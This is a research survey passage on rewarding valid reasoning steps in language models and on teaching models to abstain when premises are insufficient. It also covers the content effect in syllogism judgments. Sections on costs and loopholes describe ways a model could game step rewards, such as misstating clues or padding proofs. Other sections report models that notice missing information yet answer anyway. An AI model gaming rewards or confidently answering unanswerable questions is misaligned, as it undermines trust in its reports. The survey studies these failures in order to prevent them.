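Zhang and colleagues trained four models on ProverQA: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, from the developer THUDM. On all four, they compared PROOF-R1 with supervised fine-tuning on verified proofs. These are the results on the hard problems, in percent:

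| Model | Right answers with PROOF-R1 | Entailed steps: fine-tuning | Entailed steps: PROOF-R1 | Steps that also fit their rule: fine-tuning | Steps that also fit their rule: PROOF-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 9.5 | 19.4 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 80.2 | 75.3 | 90.8 | 45.2 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.6 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 56.0 | 90.2 |

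The method worked much better on GLM-Z1 and Qwen3, the two models with a built-in thinking mode. With the other two, most steps on hard problems still failed the rule test. One early mistake can cause several of these failures, because every step that relies on a rejected conclusion also fails.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models using GRPO with a reward for only the answer and format. Across all difficulty levels, 94.2% of Qwen3-8B's steps were entailed after this training, compared with 96.6% after PROOF-R1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 68.1% and 70.2%, though the gap grew to about 10 points on the hard problems. The differences were larger on the rule test, where Qwen3-8B scored 82.2% after answer-and-format training and 94.4% after PROOF-R1, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.5% and 41.2%. Much of PROOF-R1's advantage was therefore in naming the right rule for a step, which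 makes a proof easier to check but doesn't determine whether the step is valid.

The gains in accuracy were modest. Trained with PROOF-R1, Qwen2.5-7B got 62.8% of all problems right, compared with 59.6% for the best alternative. On Qwen3-8B, two systems that need no training did slightly better than PROOF-R1, but their responses were much longer. LogicAgent, which uses a solver for the deduction, generated about 12,600 tokens per response. Graph of Verification, which uses a language model to check several candidate solutions, generated about 9,100. The model trained with PROOF-R1 generated about 1,200.

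Zhang and colleagues then removed the main parts of the method one at a time. Without the step checks, the share of Qwen3-8B's steps on hard problems that passed the rule test fell from 90.2% to 57.7%. Without tracing the steps behind the answer, that share fell only to 85.7%, but accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 89.6%. They also measured the angle between the directions in which credit for valid steps and credit for right answers change Qwen2.5-7B's parameters. It was about 97° in the early layers and 127° in the last one. Above 90°, a change that serves one goal works partly against the other.

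The solver itself seems reliable. Zhang and colleagues rechecked Qwen2.5-7B's steps with three other programs, and the verification rates were identical.

Some proofs in FOLIO, a set of problems written by people, need seven kinds of inference about "all" and "some" that were absent from training, such as going from "something is A" and "every A is B" to "something is B". Among steps using these rules, the share that were entailed rose from 63.2% for the original Qwen3-8B to 86.2% after PROOF-R1, and the share that also fit their rule rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.8%, or three answers out of 153. The test used only 51 problems. The prompt also named and explained the new rules, so the model had learned to apply an unfamiliar rule from a description, which is useful but easier than working out for itself that an inference is valid.

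On ProofWriter's problems, the gains were larger. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 94.9%, and the share of entailed steps from 77.1% to 97.6%.

### Scoring whole traces or pairs of traces

Chen and colleagues had used a similar format for steps in PRoSFI, their method from March 2026, but gave the whole trace a single score. The score is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but at least one step fails, 0.1 if only the format is right, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B answered 93.0% of the hard ProverQA problems correctly. The judge found both a right answer and valid reasoning in 76.1% of attempts, up from 22.0% with the outcome reward.

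They repeated the comparison on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, following the set-up of Logic-RL. On puzzles with eight characters, 94.3% of answers were right after training with the outcome reward, but only 47.9% were right and had valid reasoning. With PRoSFI, the figures were 97.4% and 80.9%.

A single score for a whole trace gives little guidance about what went wrong, because a trace with one bad step gets the same 0.3 as a trace with ten. It also penalizes the good steps along with the bad one. PROOF-R1 avoids this by scoring each step. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of steps passed the rule test with PROOF-R1 and 89.3% with PRoSFI.

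That comparison doesn't settle which method is better. Zhang and colleagues had to write their own version of PRoSFI because the original code wasn't available. With Qwen2.5-7B, none of the methods they compared with PROOF-R1 got much more than 40% of the hard problems right. Chen and colleagues had reported 93.0% for PRoSFI on the same base model, but they had left out problems whose answer is "uncertain", which makes the task easier, and the training settings also differed.

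Chen and colleagues first tried having the model write complete proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Only 13.8% of its attempts on hard problems earned the full reward. The few proofs that Lean accepted usually consisted of one general-purpose command that had little to do with the model's written reasoning. Listing the conclusions and leaving the proof of each step to a program was much easier for a model of this size.

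The list of steps remains useful after training because a user can sample several attempts and keep one whose steps all pass. The more attempts Chen and colleagues sampled, the more often PRoSFI produced a right answer with valid reasoning. Majority voting among the outcome-trained model's attempts brought no such improvement.

*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem prover to ordinary written reasoning, so the model doesn't need to produce a special list. It translates each step into logic and tries to reduce the ambiguity of natural language as it does so. According to Zhang and colleagues, it then builds preference pairs from traces by the model and by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A preference pair is two responses to the same question, one better than the other, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. VeriCoT also turns solver-checked reasoning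 into training examples and preference pairs.

If the pairs are prepared in advance, no prover has to run during training. But the pairs don't change as the model improves, so they may not cover its later mistakes. In PROOF-R1 and PRoSFI, the checker scores the model's latest attempts.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A model rewarded for valid steps could earn reward by writing obvious ones, such as repeatedly concluding from "the contract is a trial contract" that the contract is a trial contract. PROOF-R1's progress test excludes these repetitions. The SPRING method in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) centers on novelty.

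In SPRING, a step is new if it follows from the problem but not from the accepted steps before it, and doesn't just restate a clue. The solver checks whether the accepted steps are compatible with both the new conclusion and its negation. If they are, the conclusion adds information. The reward also favors right answers and steps that fit the final answer, and it penalizes contradictions.

Ali and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. The model solved 73.7% of the puzzles with the full reward and 61.4% without the novelty reward. Its successful solutions averaged 22.4 steps with the novelty reward and 35.2 without it. In both cases, at least 98% of the steps the solver could read in these solutions were valid, so much of the extra length probably came from correct but unnecessary steps. The best outcome-only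 training reached 67.3%, so SPRING without the novelty reward did worse than training with no step feedback. On the other two benchmarks, it still did better than outcome-only training, by margins ranging from slight to clear.

The reduced version only penalized contradictions and rewarded consistency with the answer. It gave no points for validity, so this is not quite a test of rewarding every valid step. It does show that a poorly chosen step signal can be worse than none.

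SPRING also has loopholes. Its definition of novelty would include a step that merely joins two clues with "and", since the result is not equivalent to either clue. And SPRING tests each conclusion against all the premises, so it would accept the fallacious step about the contract and reward it as new.

### How good are traces trained only on answers?

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that outcome rewards teach valid reasoning very poorly, but an audit by Wang and colleagues is more favorable. They trained Qwen3-4B with an outcome reward on problems from their generator, ScaleLogic, then had it attempt 500 new problems four times each. For the 1,768 attempts with the right answer, a program extracted every assertion, leaving out suppositions, and a theorem prover checked whether the premises entailed each assertion. They ran the same audit on a model fine-tuned on correct proofs.

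| | Outcome reward | Fine-tuning on proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions per trace | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Entailed assertions | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Traces that explicitly derive the answer | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Traces whose earlier assertions support the answer | 89.4% | 97.7% |

The rates of entailed assertions look similar, but the traces differ greatly in length. With 50.5 assertions per trace and an error rate of 5.4%, the outcome-trained model makes about 2.7 false assertions per trace. If errors were independent, its chance of producing a trace without any would be 0.946^50.5, or about 6%, compared with 0.982^6.6, or about 89%, for the fine-tuned model. To match that 89%, a model writing 50-step traces would need about 99.8% of its assertions to be correct.

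Yet in 89.4% of the outcome-trained model's traces, the earlier assertions supported the answer. Both numbers can be true because a false assertion doesn't affect the answer if the model never uses it or abandons that line of thought. Errors probably also cluster in a few traces, which would leave more than 6% without errors. Wang and colleagues don't report how many had none. They add that the 10.6% of traces without support include some valid arguments, because their program can fail to recognize ones that skip steps or work by elimination.

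The calculation also helps reconcile this audit with the 22% found by Chen and colleagues, whose judge required the whole argument to be valid. A model can get most steps right and still rarely write a long trace without a mistake. The audit was also more lenient in that it tested assertions against all the premises, so the fallacious conclusion about the contract would have counted as correct.

The choice of problems probably matters too. Chen and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, so even a worthless argument would reach the right one about half the time. A careless argument is much less likely to lead to the right answer in ScaleLogic, which gives four candidates and makes each wrong one a near miss. Problems like ScaleLogic's make an outcome reward depend more on valid reasoning, even when the steps aren't checked.

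Fine-tuning on proofs produced cleaner traces, but the model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%. Training with the outcome reward instead raised the average to 55.7%. On ZebraLogic, the model started at 64.7% accuracy and scored 4.1% after fine-tuning and 75.1% after training with the outcome reward. A developer who wants valid steps would do better to check the model's own attempts than to have it copy short proofs, at least with this training recipe.

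Another small comparison suggests that checking steps may improve a model's calibration. In *Logic-Verified GRPO*, a model with 3 billion parameters gained 8 to 10 points on logic problems with either of two versions of GRPO, but its confidence matched its accuracy much better with the version that used step scores from a solver.

### Costs and loopholes

Checking reasoning steps adds little computing time. On four graphics cards, 100 training steps for Qwen3-8B took 4.70 hours with an outcome reward, 4.86 with PROOF-R1 and 5.31 with PRoSFI. Fine-tuning on proofs took 0.19 hours, not counting the work of producing the proofs. Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts and updating the model, and a solver checks these short formulas quickly.

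The need for formal premises is a more serious limit. Generated problems come with them, but contracts and patients' notes have to be translated into logic, which can introduce errors. The methods handle this differently, which also affects how a model could exploit each one.

| Method | What earns reward | Source of the formal premises | Possible loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Right answer and format | Not needed | Guesses and bad arguments that reach the right answer |
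| PRoSFI | Right answer, with more if all steps pass | The problem | Free reasoning that differs from the listed steps |
| PROOF-R1 | Each step, plus the answer for the steps behind it | The problem | The same, and valid but pointless steps |
| SPRING | Right answer, new conclusions and consistency | The model | Misread clues, and good conclusions with bad reasons |
| LogicReward | The better trace in each pair | Automatic translation | Translation errors that make a bad step look valid |

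In SPRING, the model writes the formal premises that the solver uses to check the model's steps. Ali and colleagues require these premises to be consistent and to allow only one answer, which prevents the model from writing contradictory premises, from which any conclusion would follow. But the model could still misstate a clue, reason perfectly from the wrong version, and earn some reward for solving a different puzzle. Under the published formula, a wrong answer reached this way can earn up to 0.60, while a right answer with flawless steps can earn 1.55.

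PROOF-R1 closes that loophole by supplying the premises, but a model could still pad its proofs with unnecessary steps. Joining two known facts with "and" is valid, follows a permitted rule and is sometimes necessary, so such a step can earn a full score even when the answer doesn't depend on it. There is no sign of such padding. Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 355 tokens after training, almost exactly as many as before, and the number of steps behind its answers moved closer to the number in the reference proofs.

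All these checks are designed for conclusions that have a proof. In *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model argues separately that a statement is true, that it is false and that the premises leave it open, and each argument receives its own credit. This raised average scores across six benchmarks by 1.8 to 6.4% over the best alternative, depending on the model. Lean checks the proofs in the first two arguments. For the third, the reward can only compare the model's verdict with the answer key and check that it fits the rest of the response, because failing to find a proof does not show that none exists. A solver could show that the premises leave the statement open by finding two situations that fit them, one where the statement is true and one where it is false, as in the lantern problem, but VeriLogic's reward doesn't use this test.

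## Teaching a model to stop when the premises are not enough

A model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for stopping. Liu and colleagues therefore built two collections in which about half of the problems have no answer. They used these to train models in honest deduction, which means answering if the premises entail an answer and abstaining otherwise.

### Chains with a missing link

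The first collection, GraphLA, consists of price puzzles. Here is a small one:

1. A soup costs $4.
2. Two salads cost $2 more than three soups.
3. A pie costs $5 less than three salads.
4. A pie and two coffees together cost $22.

How much does a coffee cost? Three soups cost $12, so two salads cost $14 and one costs $7. Three salads cost $21, so a pie costs $16. That leaves $6 for two coffees, or $3 each.

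If we delete statement 3, a salad still costs $7, but nothing connects salads to pies. A pie could cost $16 and a coffee $3, or a pie could cost $10 and a coffee $6. Both price lists fit the remaining statements, so the right answer is "Unknown".

The training problems have 15 prices, chains of 5 to 14 links, and extra equations that do not lead to the answer. To make a problem unanswerable, the program deletes one equation from the chain. The deleted equation can be far from the dish in the question, so a model may have to work through most of the problem before it can tell that the answer can't be determined.

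GraphLI uses chains of implications instead. If Ana revises, Ben volunteers; if Ben volunteers, Cara votes; and if Cara votes, Dan misses the bus. It follows that if Ana revises, Dan misses the bus. The program makes such arguments invalid by deleting a premise, altering one, or altering the conclusion. For example, it might change the conclusion to "if Dan misses the bus, Ana revises", which uses the same words but doesn't follow. Like the near misses described earlier, the changed problems look much like the originals.

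The model answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the conclusion can be drawn. A "no" can therefore mean that the premises rule out the conclusion or that they neither prove nor disprove it, so GraphLI is more a test of whether a model recognizes entailment than of whether it abstains.

### Why GRPO can fail, and how ANCHOR helps

GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group by computing an advantage, which is the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are).

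Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero. If a correct trace replaces one of the wrong attempts, the average score becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation becomes √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct trace then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.38.

Liu and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on GraphLA, and all three ended up answering "Unknown" to every problem. This probably happened because the models almost never solved the long chains, so they learned nothing from the answerable problems, while on the unanswerable half, attempts that answered "Unknown" scored higher than attempts that gave a number. Once a model always answers "Unknown", all its attempts at a given problem get the same score, so GRPO can't correct the habit.

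Liu and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, adds a correct trace to every group of the model's attempts and treats it as though the model had written it. The program that generates the problems also produces these traces, which explore every branch of the puzzle and leave the one that leads to the answer until last. With five attempts by the model and one added trace, the trace has an advantage of about +2.24 if all five attempts fail, but only about +0.45 if four succeed. ANCHOR therefore works like supervised fine-tuning whose effect weakens as the model improves.

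The table gives the percentage of all test problems that each model got right. Curriculum learning here means training with GRPO on easier problems first and then on the full ones.

| Training | GraphLA: 0.6B | GraphLA: 1.7B | GraphLA: 3B | GraphLI: 0.6B | GraphLI: 1.7B | GraphLI: 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.8 | 66.5 | 53.7 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 53.7 |
| GRPO | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 61.0 | 78.3 | 50.3 |
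| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 52.5 | 61.4 | 51.3 | 58.0 | 64.3 | 51.7 |
| Curriculum learning | 50.0 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| ANCHOR | 60.6 | 99.3 | 65.7 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 78.3 |
| ANCHOR with curriculum | 63.0 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 81.7 |

The models are Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B. ANCHOR beat plain GRPO in all six cases, but curriculum learning beat ANCHOR in four of them. However, curriculum learning depends on someone choosing the right easy problems. The 3B model succeeded on GraphLA after starting with puzzles of five prices, but failed completely after starting with puzzles of eight.

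An overall score can also hide a model that abstains too readily. After ANCHOR, the 3B model recognized 91.9% of the unanswerable GraphLA problems but solved only 39.4% of the answerable ones. The 1.7B model got 99.3% of both kinds right, so the method can teach a model both to solve problems and to recognize unanswerable ones, at least on puzzles for which a program can write perfect traces.

### What ordinary reasoning training does to abstention

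The usual outcome reward discourages abstention. If every training problem is solvable, "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess occasionally scores 1. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models this way on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined at most 1% after training. Shi and colleagues call this drop in abstention the hallucination tax.

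*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect across 20 collections of questions. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, without stating the dog's weight. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained from unanswerable questions 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were made from, and the drop extended to mathematics and science.

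When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Model size had almost no effect on abstention. Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause of poor abstention. In Tülu 3, a family of models with published copies from each stage of training, abstention on questions with missing context had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning examples included too few such questions.

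Deleting one number from a school mathematics problem gives a cleaner test. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this to 582 problems in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. GPT-4o abstained on 46.9% of them and wrote about 200 tokens per response, as it did for intact problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, abstained on only 16.5%, and its responses grew from about 1,200 tokens on intact problems to 3,200. However, OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 55.7%, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily make a model worse at abstaining.

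In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models from six families. Even when the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and this gap was wider than in the ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a small comparison study.

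Results for larger commercial models depend on what information is missing. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports scores from a competition on conversations about supplied documents. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.78 on answerable questions and 0.79 on unanswerable ones, but only 0.34 on underspecified questions, which omit details or allow several readings. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77 on answerable questions and 0.32 on underspecified ones. These scores rate whole responses, not just the decision to abstain, and newer versions have replaced both models.

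### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Models often notice missing information and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured detection and abstention separately in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with GRPO on a set of problems, some with missing premises. This raised its abstention rate on problems with missing premises from 21.1% to 63.6%, though its traces mentioned the missing information in 77.8% of cases.

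Judge-Then-Solve trains a model to check at the start of its trace whether it has enough information and to write down a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop and abstain. The reward includes a point for following the verdict. After this training, models abstained in nearly all the cases where they noticed a gap, though that figure excludes any gaps they missed.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead reward a model for stopping soon after it notices the gap. They found that models usually mention the missing information within the first quarter of the trace. Their reward, SURE, is

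The score is 0.5, plus 0.5 if the response is right, minus 0.5 times the share of the trace that comes after the gap is first mentioned.

A model that notices a gap in the premises in sentence 5 scores 1 if it stops there and abstains, but 0.625 if it writes 15 more sentences first. In principle, it could also score 1 by not mentioning the gap until the end, but the trained models didn't do this. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and traces became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a simple length penalty.

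If models already notice most gaps, they may need very little training. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, which omitted the price for the first minutes. They gave a frozen copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and abstain otherwise. They then trained the model, without that instruction, to match the copy's predictions for each next token. The training consisted of ten updates and used no answer key. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 744 test questions, in percent:

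| | Right answers to answerable questions | Abstentions on unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 90.3 | 74.8 | 0.6 |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0 | 76.7 | 0.9 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1 | 86.1 | 3.2 |

When Li and Gu restored the missing price and trained on that version, the gain disappeared. This suggests that the gain came from the missing premise rather than the extra practice. The method worked about as well on the 8B model but less well on the 1.7B model, which abstained on 64.1% of unanswerable questions after training, compared with 69.6% with only the instruction in its prompt.

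One example is unlikely to be enough for GraphLA. A missing payphone rate is easy to spot, so the model only has to learn to stop when it sees one. In a 14-link chain, the model has to do most of the deduction before it can find the gap, which is why Liu and colleagues' models needed worked traces or easier problems first.

A model that notices missing information may still accept whatever is provided to fill the gap. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model correctly said it couldn't work out a total without a price. When the question included an invented price of $3, the model used it without comment.

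### How many unanswerable problems, and what reward

To reduce the hallucination tax, Shi and colleagues replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Qwen2.5-7B still answered most unanswerable questions when 1% of the problems were replaced, but it declined about 80% of them at 10% replacement and about 95% at 30% or 50%. At 50%, however, its accuracy on solvable problems had fallen from about 55% to 45%. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely changed at 10% and needed 30% for a clear improvement.

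The right share of unanswerable problems in the training data depends on the method. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used about 30% in *Abstain-R1*, and Tsvilodub and colleagues used about 60%. Li and Gu could train only on unanswerable problems because the frozen copy still tries to solve answerable ones. Under an ordinary reward, a model trained only on unanswerable problems would learn to abstain every time.

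The labels also need checking. Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to write the unanswerable versions by deleting information or making it vague, and a manual review found about 87% of its changes correct. Some of the other versions may still have been solvable, in which case training rewarded the model for declining to answer them.

The reward matters as much as the share. *TIAR* (2026) starts from a scheme in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when p is below 50%. More generally, if a wrong answer loses c points, abstaining is better when p is below c/(1 + c). With c = 3, for example, the model should answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead controls the abstention rate by adjusting the reward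 for abstaining.

Other schemes use the answer key to judge whether an abstention was appropriate. Leaving out points for format and length, the scores are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining on a solvable problem | Abstaining on an unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TIAR*'s starting point | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
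| Liang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing |

Suppose a problem has probability q of being unanswerable, and a model would solve it half the time if it is solvable. Under Shi and colleagues' rule, abstaining earns q on average and answering earns 0.5 × (1 − q), so abstaining scores higher once q exceeds one third. Under Gu and colleagues' rule, abstaining earns q − (1 − q), so q has to exceed three fifths. The penalty for abstaining on a solvable problem discourages needless abstention. But it also means that a wrong answer to such a problem scores higher than abstaining, which may be acceptable for a puzzle but not for the dose of a drug.

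Over-abstention doesn't show up in a test made only of unanswerable questions. The models trained with GRPO would score 100% on GraphLA if it were such a test. Shi and colleagues' tests could also miss over-abstention on factual questions. After training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. They interpret such gains as models recognizing the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had started declining every factual question would have scored just as well.

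A fair test therefore needs answerable questions of the same kind, ideally the same problem with and without the crucial premise. It should report how often the model abstains on the answerable version as well as how often it answers correctly. In Li and Gu's experiments, training on some other single problems raised the rate of needless abstentions to nearly 7%.

### "The premises do not settle it" and "I do not know"

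A model may fail to answer because the premises leave the question open or because it can't find the derivation. In the contract example, if the model says that the signing date is missing, the reader knows what to look for. When it says "I couldn't work it out", it is reporting its own failure, and a better reasoner might succeed with the same documents. Some questions also have no known answer, so further details wouldn't help. AbstentionBench puts these in a separate category from questions with missing context.

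Rewards often blur the difference between a problem that is too hard for the model and one that lacks the necessary premises. Shi and colleagues' rule rewards a model for writing "I don't know" when a problem is unanswerable. If the model has no chance of solving a hard problem, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering, even if there is only a slight chance that the problem is unanswerable. The model can then learn to treat difficulty as a sign of missing information. *TIAR* goes further by raising the reward for abstaining as more of the model's attempts fail, whether or not the premises settle the question. That may be sensible for teaching a model to admit its limits, but it doesn't teach the model to report honestly whether the premises are sufficient.

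Liang and colleagues' reward comes closer. The model still writes "I don't know", but it earns most of the credit only if it explains why the question can't be answered. A second model compares this explanation with a reference, but it can miss errors. None of the rewards in the table uses the test from the lantern problem, which would be stricter. For the price puzzle, that test would require the model to give two price lists that fit every statement but have different prices for the coffee.

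## Reasoning from premises the model takes to be false

A problem can supply every premise it needs and still be hard because one of them is counterfactual, meaning that it contradicts what the model has learned. For example, a contract might define a month as 28 days, or a teacher might ask what would follow if the Sun went round the Earth. Success on generated problems about woolen Tuesdays doesn't show that a model can reason from counterfactual premises, because no model has learned anything about woolen Tuesdays that a premise could contradict. In the cases below, everyone knows that the premise is only a supposition. A user who believes it needs a different kind of answer.

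### The content effect

People often accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion, and language models make the same mistake. Judging an argument's validity by how believable its conclusion is is called the content effect. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured this effect in ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They counted a conclusion as believable if it is true in the real world.

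The table gives an example of each of the four possible cases and the percentage of verdicts that Qwen2.5-32B got right. The second example is valid as long as canines exist, which the study assumes.

| Case | Example | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, unbelievable | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 60.9 | 93.1 |
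| Invalid, believable | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The content effect is the average gain in accuracy when belief and logic agree. When the model answered immediately, a believable conclusion raised its accuracy on valid arguments from 60.9% to 100.0%, a gain of 39.1 points. An unbelievable conclusion raised its accuracy on invalid arguments from 67.5% to 98.0%, a gain of 30.5 points. The average is 34.8 points, or 0.348 on a scale where 0 means believability makes no difference and 1 means it determines every verdict.

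Reasoning step by step lowered the effect to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.213 to 0.014 (0.017 in the study's appendix). Nine of the ten models improved. Qwen3-32B stayed at about 0.06, which was already the lowest of the ten when the models answered at once.

Believability can affect accuracy very differently on valid and invalid arguments. When Qwen3-14B answered immediately, believability changed its accuracy by 36 points on valid arguments but only 6 on invalid ones. The model often rejected valid arguments with false conclusions, though it seldom accepted invalid arguments with true ones. Rejecting valid arguments is the more damaging error when someone wants to reason from a counterfactual premise, because valid arguments from false premises often have false conclusions.

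Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They recorded activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and averaged them separately over the arguments the model labeled valid and those it labeled invalid. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space that represents validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using statements the model labeled true or false.

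In the two main models, the directions for validity and truth had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The validity direction's similarity to the directions for two other concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13. Nearly every model had at least one layer where adding or subtracting the truth direction reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts on validity. Models with more similar validity and truth directions tended to show larger content effects. But when the models reasoned step by step, the content effect was much smaller while the similarity was about the same, so the overlap cannot fully explain the effect.

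Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the overlap comes from the training text. Most valid arguments there also have true premises, so a model has few examples from which to learn the difference between validity and truth.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

A model can have a content effect of zero and still reason poorly. For example, a model that calls every argument valid scores zero by the formula above, because believability never changes its answer. The 2026 syllogism contest at SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, used a measure that detects this failure.

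In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them. Training was entirely in English, but the tests covered 12 languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Two of the four subtasks added irrelevant premises and required identifying which premises were necessary for the conclusion.

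SemEval's content effect is the average of two differences in accuracy. The first, much like the formula above, is between believable and unbelievable arguments of the same validity. The second is between valid and invalid arguments that are equally believable. A model that calls every argument valid scores 0 on the first and 100 points on the second, so its content effect is 50.

The contest ranked systems by accuracy relative to content effect. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report scores that fit this formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

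score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A perfect system scores 100. The English test had only about 190 questions, so if they were evenly divided among the four cases, a single mistake would produce a content effect of about 1 point and lower the score to about 58. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) criticizes the measure because, on such a small test, it can heavily penalize systems that are accurate and barely biased. Accuracy and content effect are therefore more informative than the ranking.

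By those figures, the basic task is nearly solved. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, gave the right verdict 98.4% of the time in English, with a content effect of 2.1 points. Its accuracy fell to 96.9% across the 12 languages, and to 87.0% when irrelevant premises were also added, with a content effect of 7.3 points.

### Familiar and invented documents

Most documents that people ask about are much longer than a syllogism. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and prepared 12 questions about each. They made ten new versions of every document by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article reported fourteen casualties (nine injured and five dead), the new numbers also had to add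 up. An AI agent drafted the material and 15 people checked it, correcting almost half of the questions and answers.

When the document was invented, all nine models did 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points worse on questions that required reasoning and had answers that changed with the names and numbers. The largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inferences that involved neither arithmetic nor dates. That figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 24.8 points.

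Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model. Over all questions, it got 95.7% right on the real documents and 92.3% on the invented ones, so it made 1.78 times as many errors on the invented documents.

Tighidet and colleagues checked how often a model's wrong answer about an invented document matched the right answer about the real one. On reasoning questions, this happened in only 1.0 to 3.2% of failures, so models rarely seem to skip the reasoning and recall the real answer. Familiarity must help in some other way, perhaps by making a document easier to follow, but the experiment doesn't identify how.

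A fully invented document also contradicts very little, since the model has learned nothing about the people and places in it. Conflict with what the model has learned arises when only some of the details are new. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose to about half, then partly recovered as the share rose further. An account of the Apollo program with some facts changed was apparently harder for the model than an account of a program that never existed.

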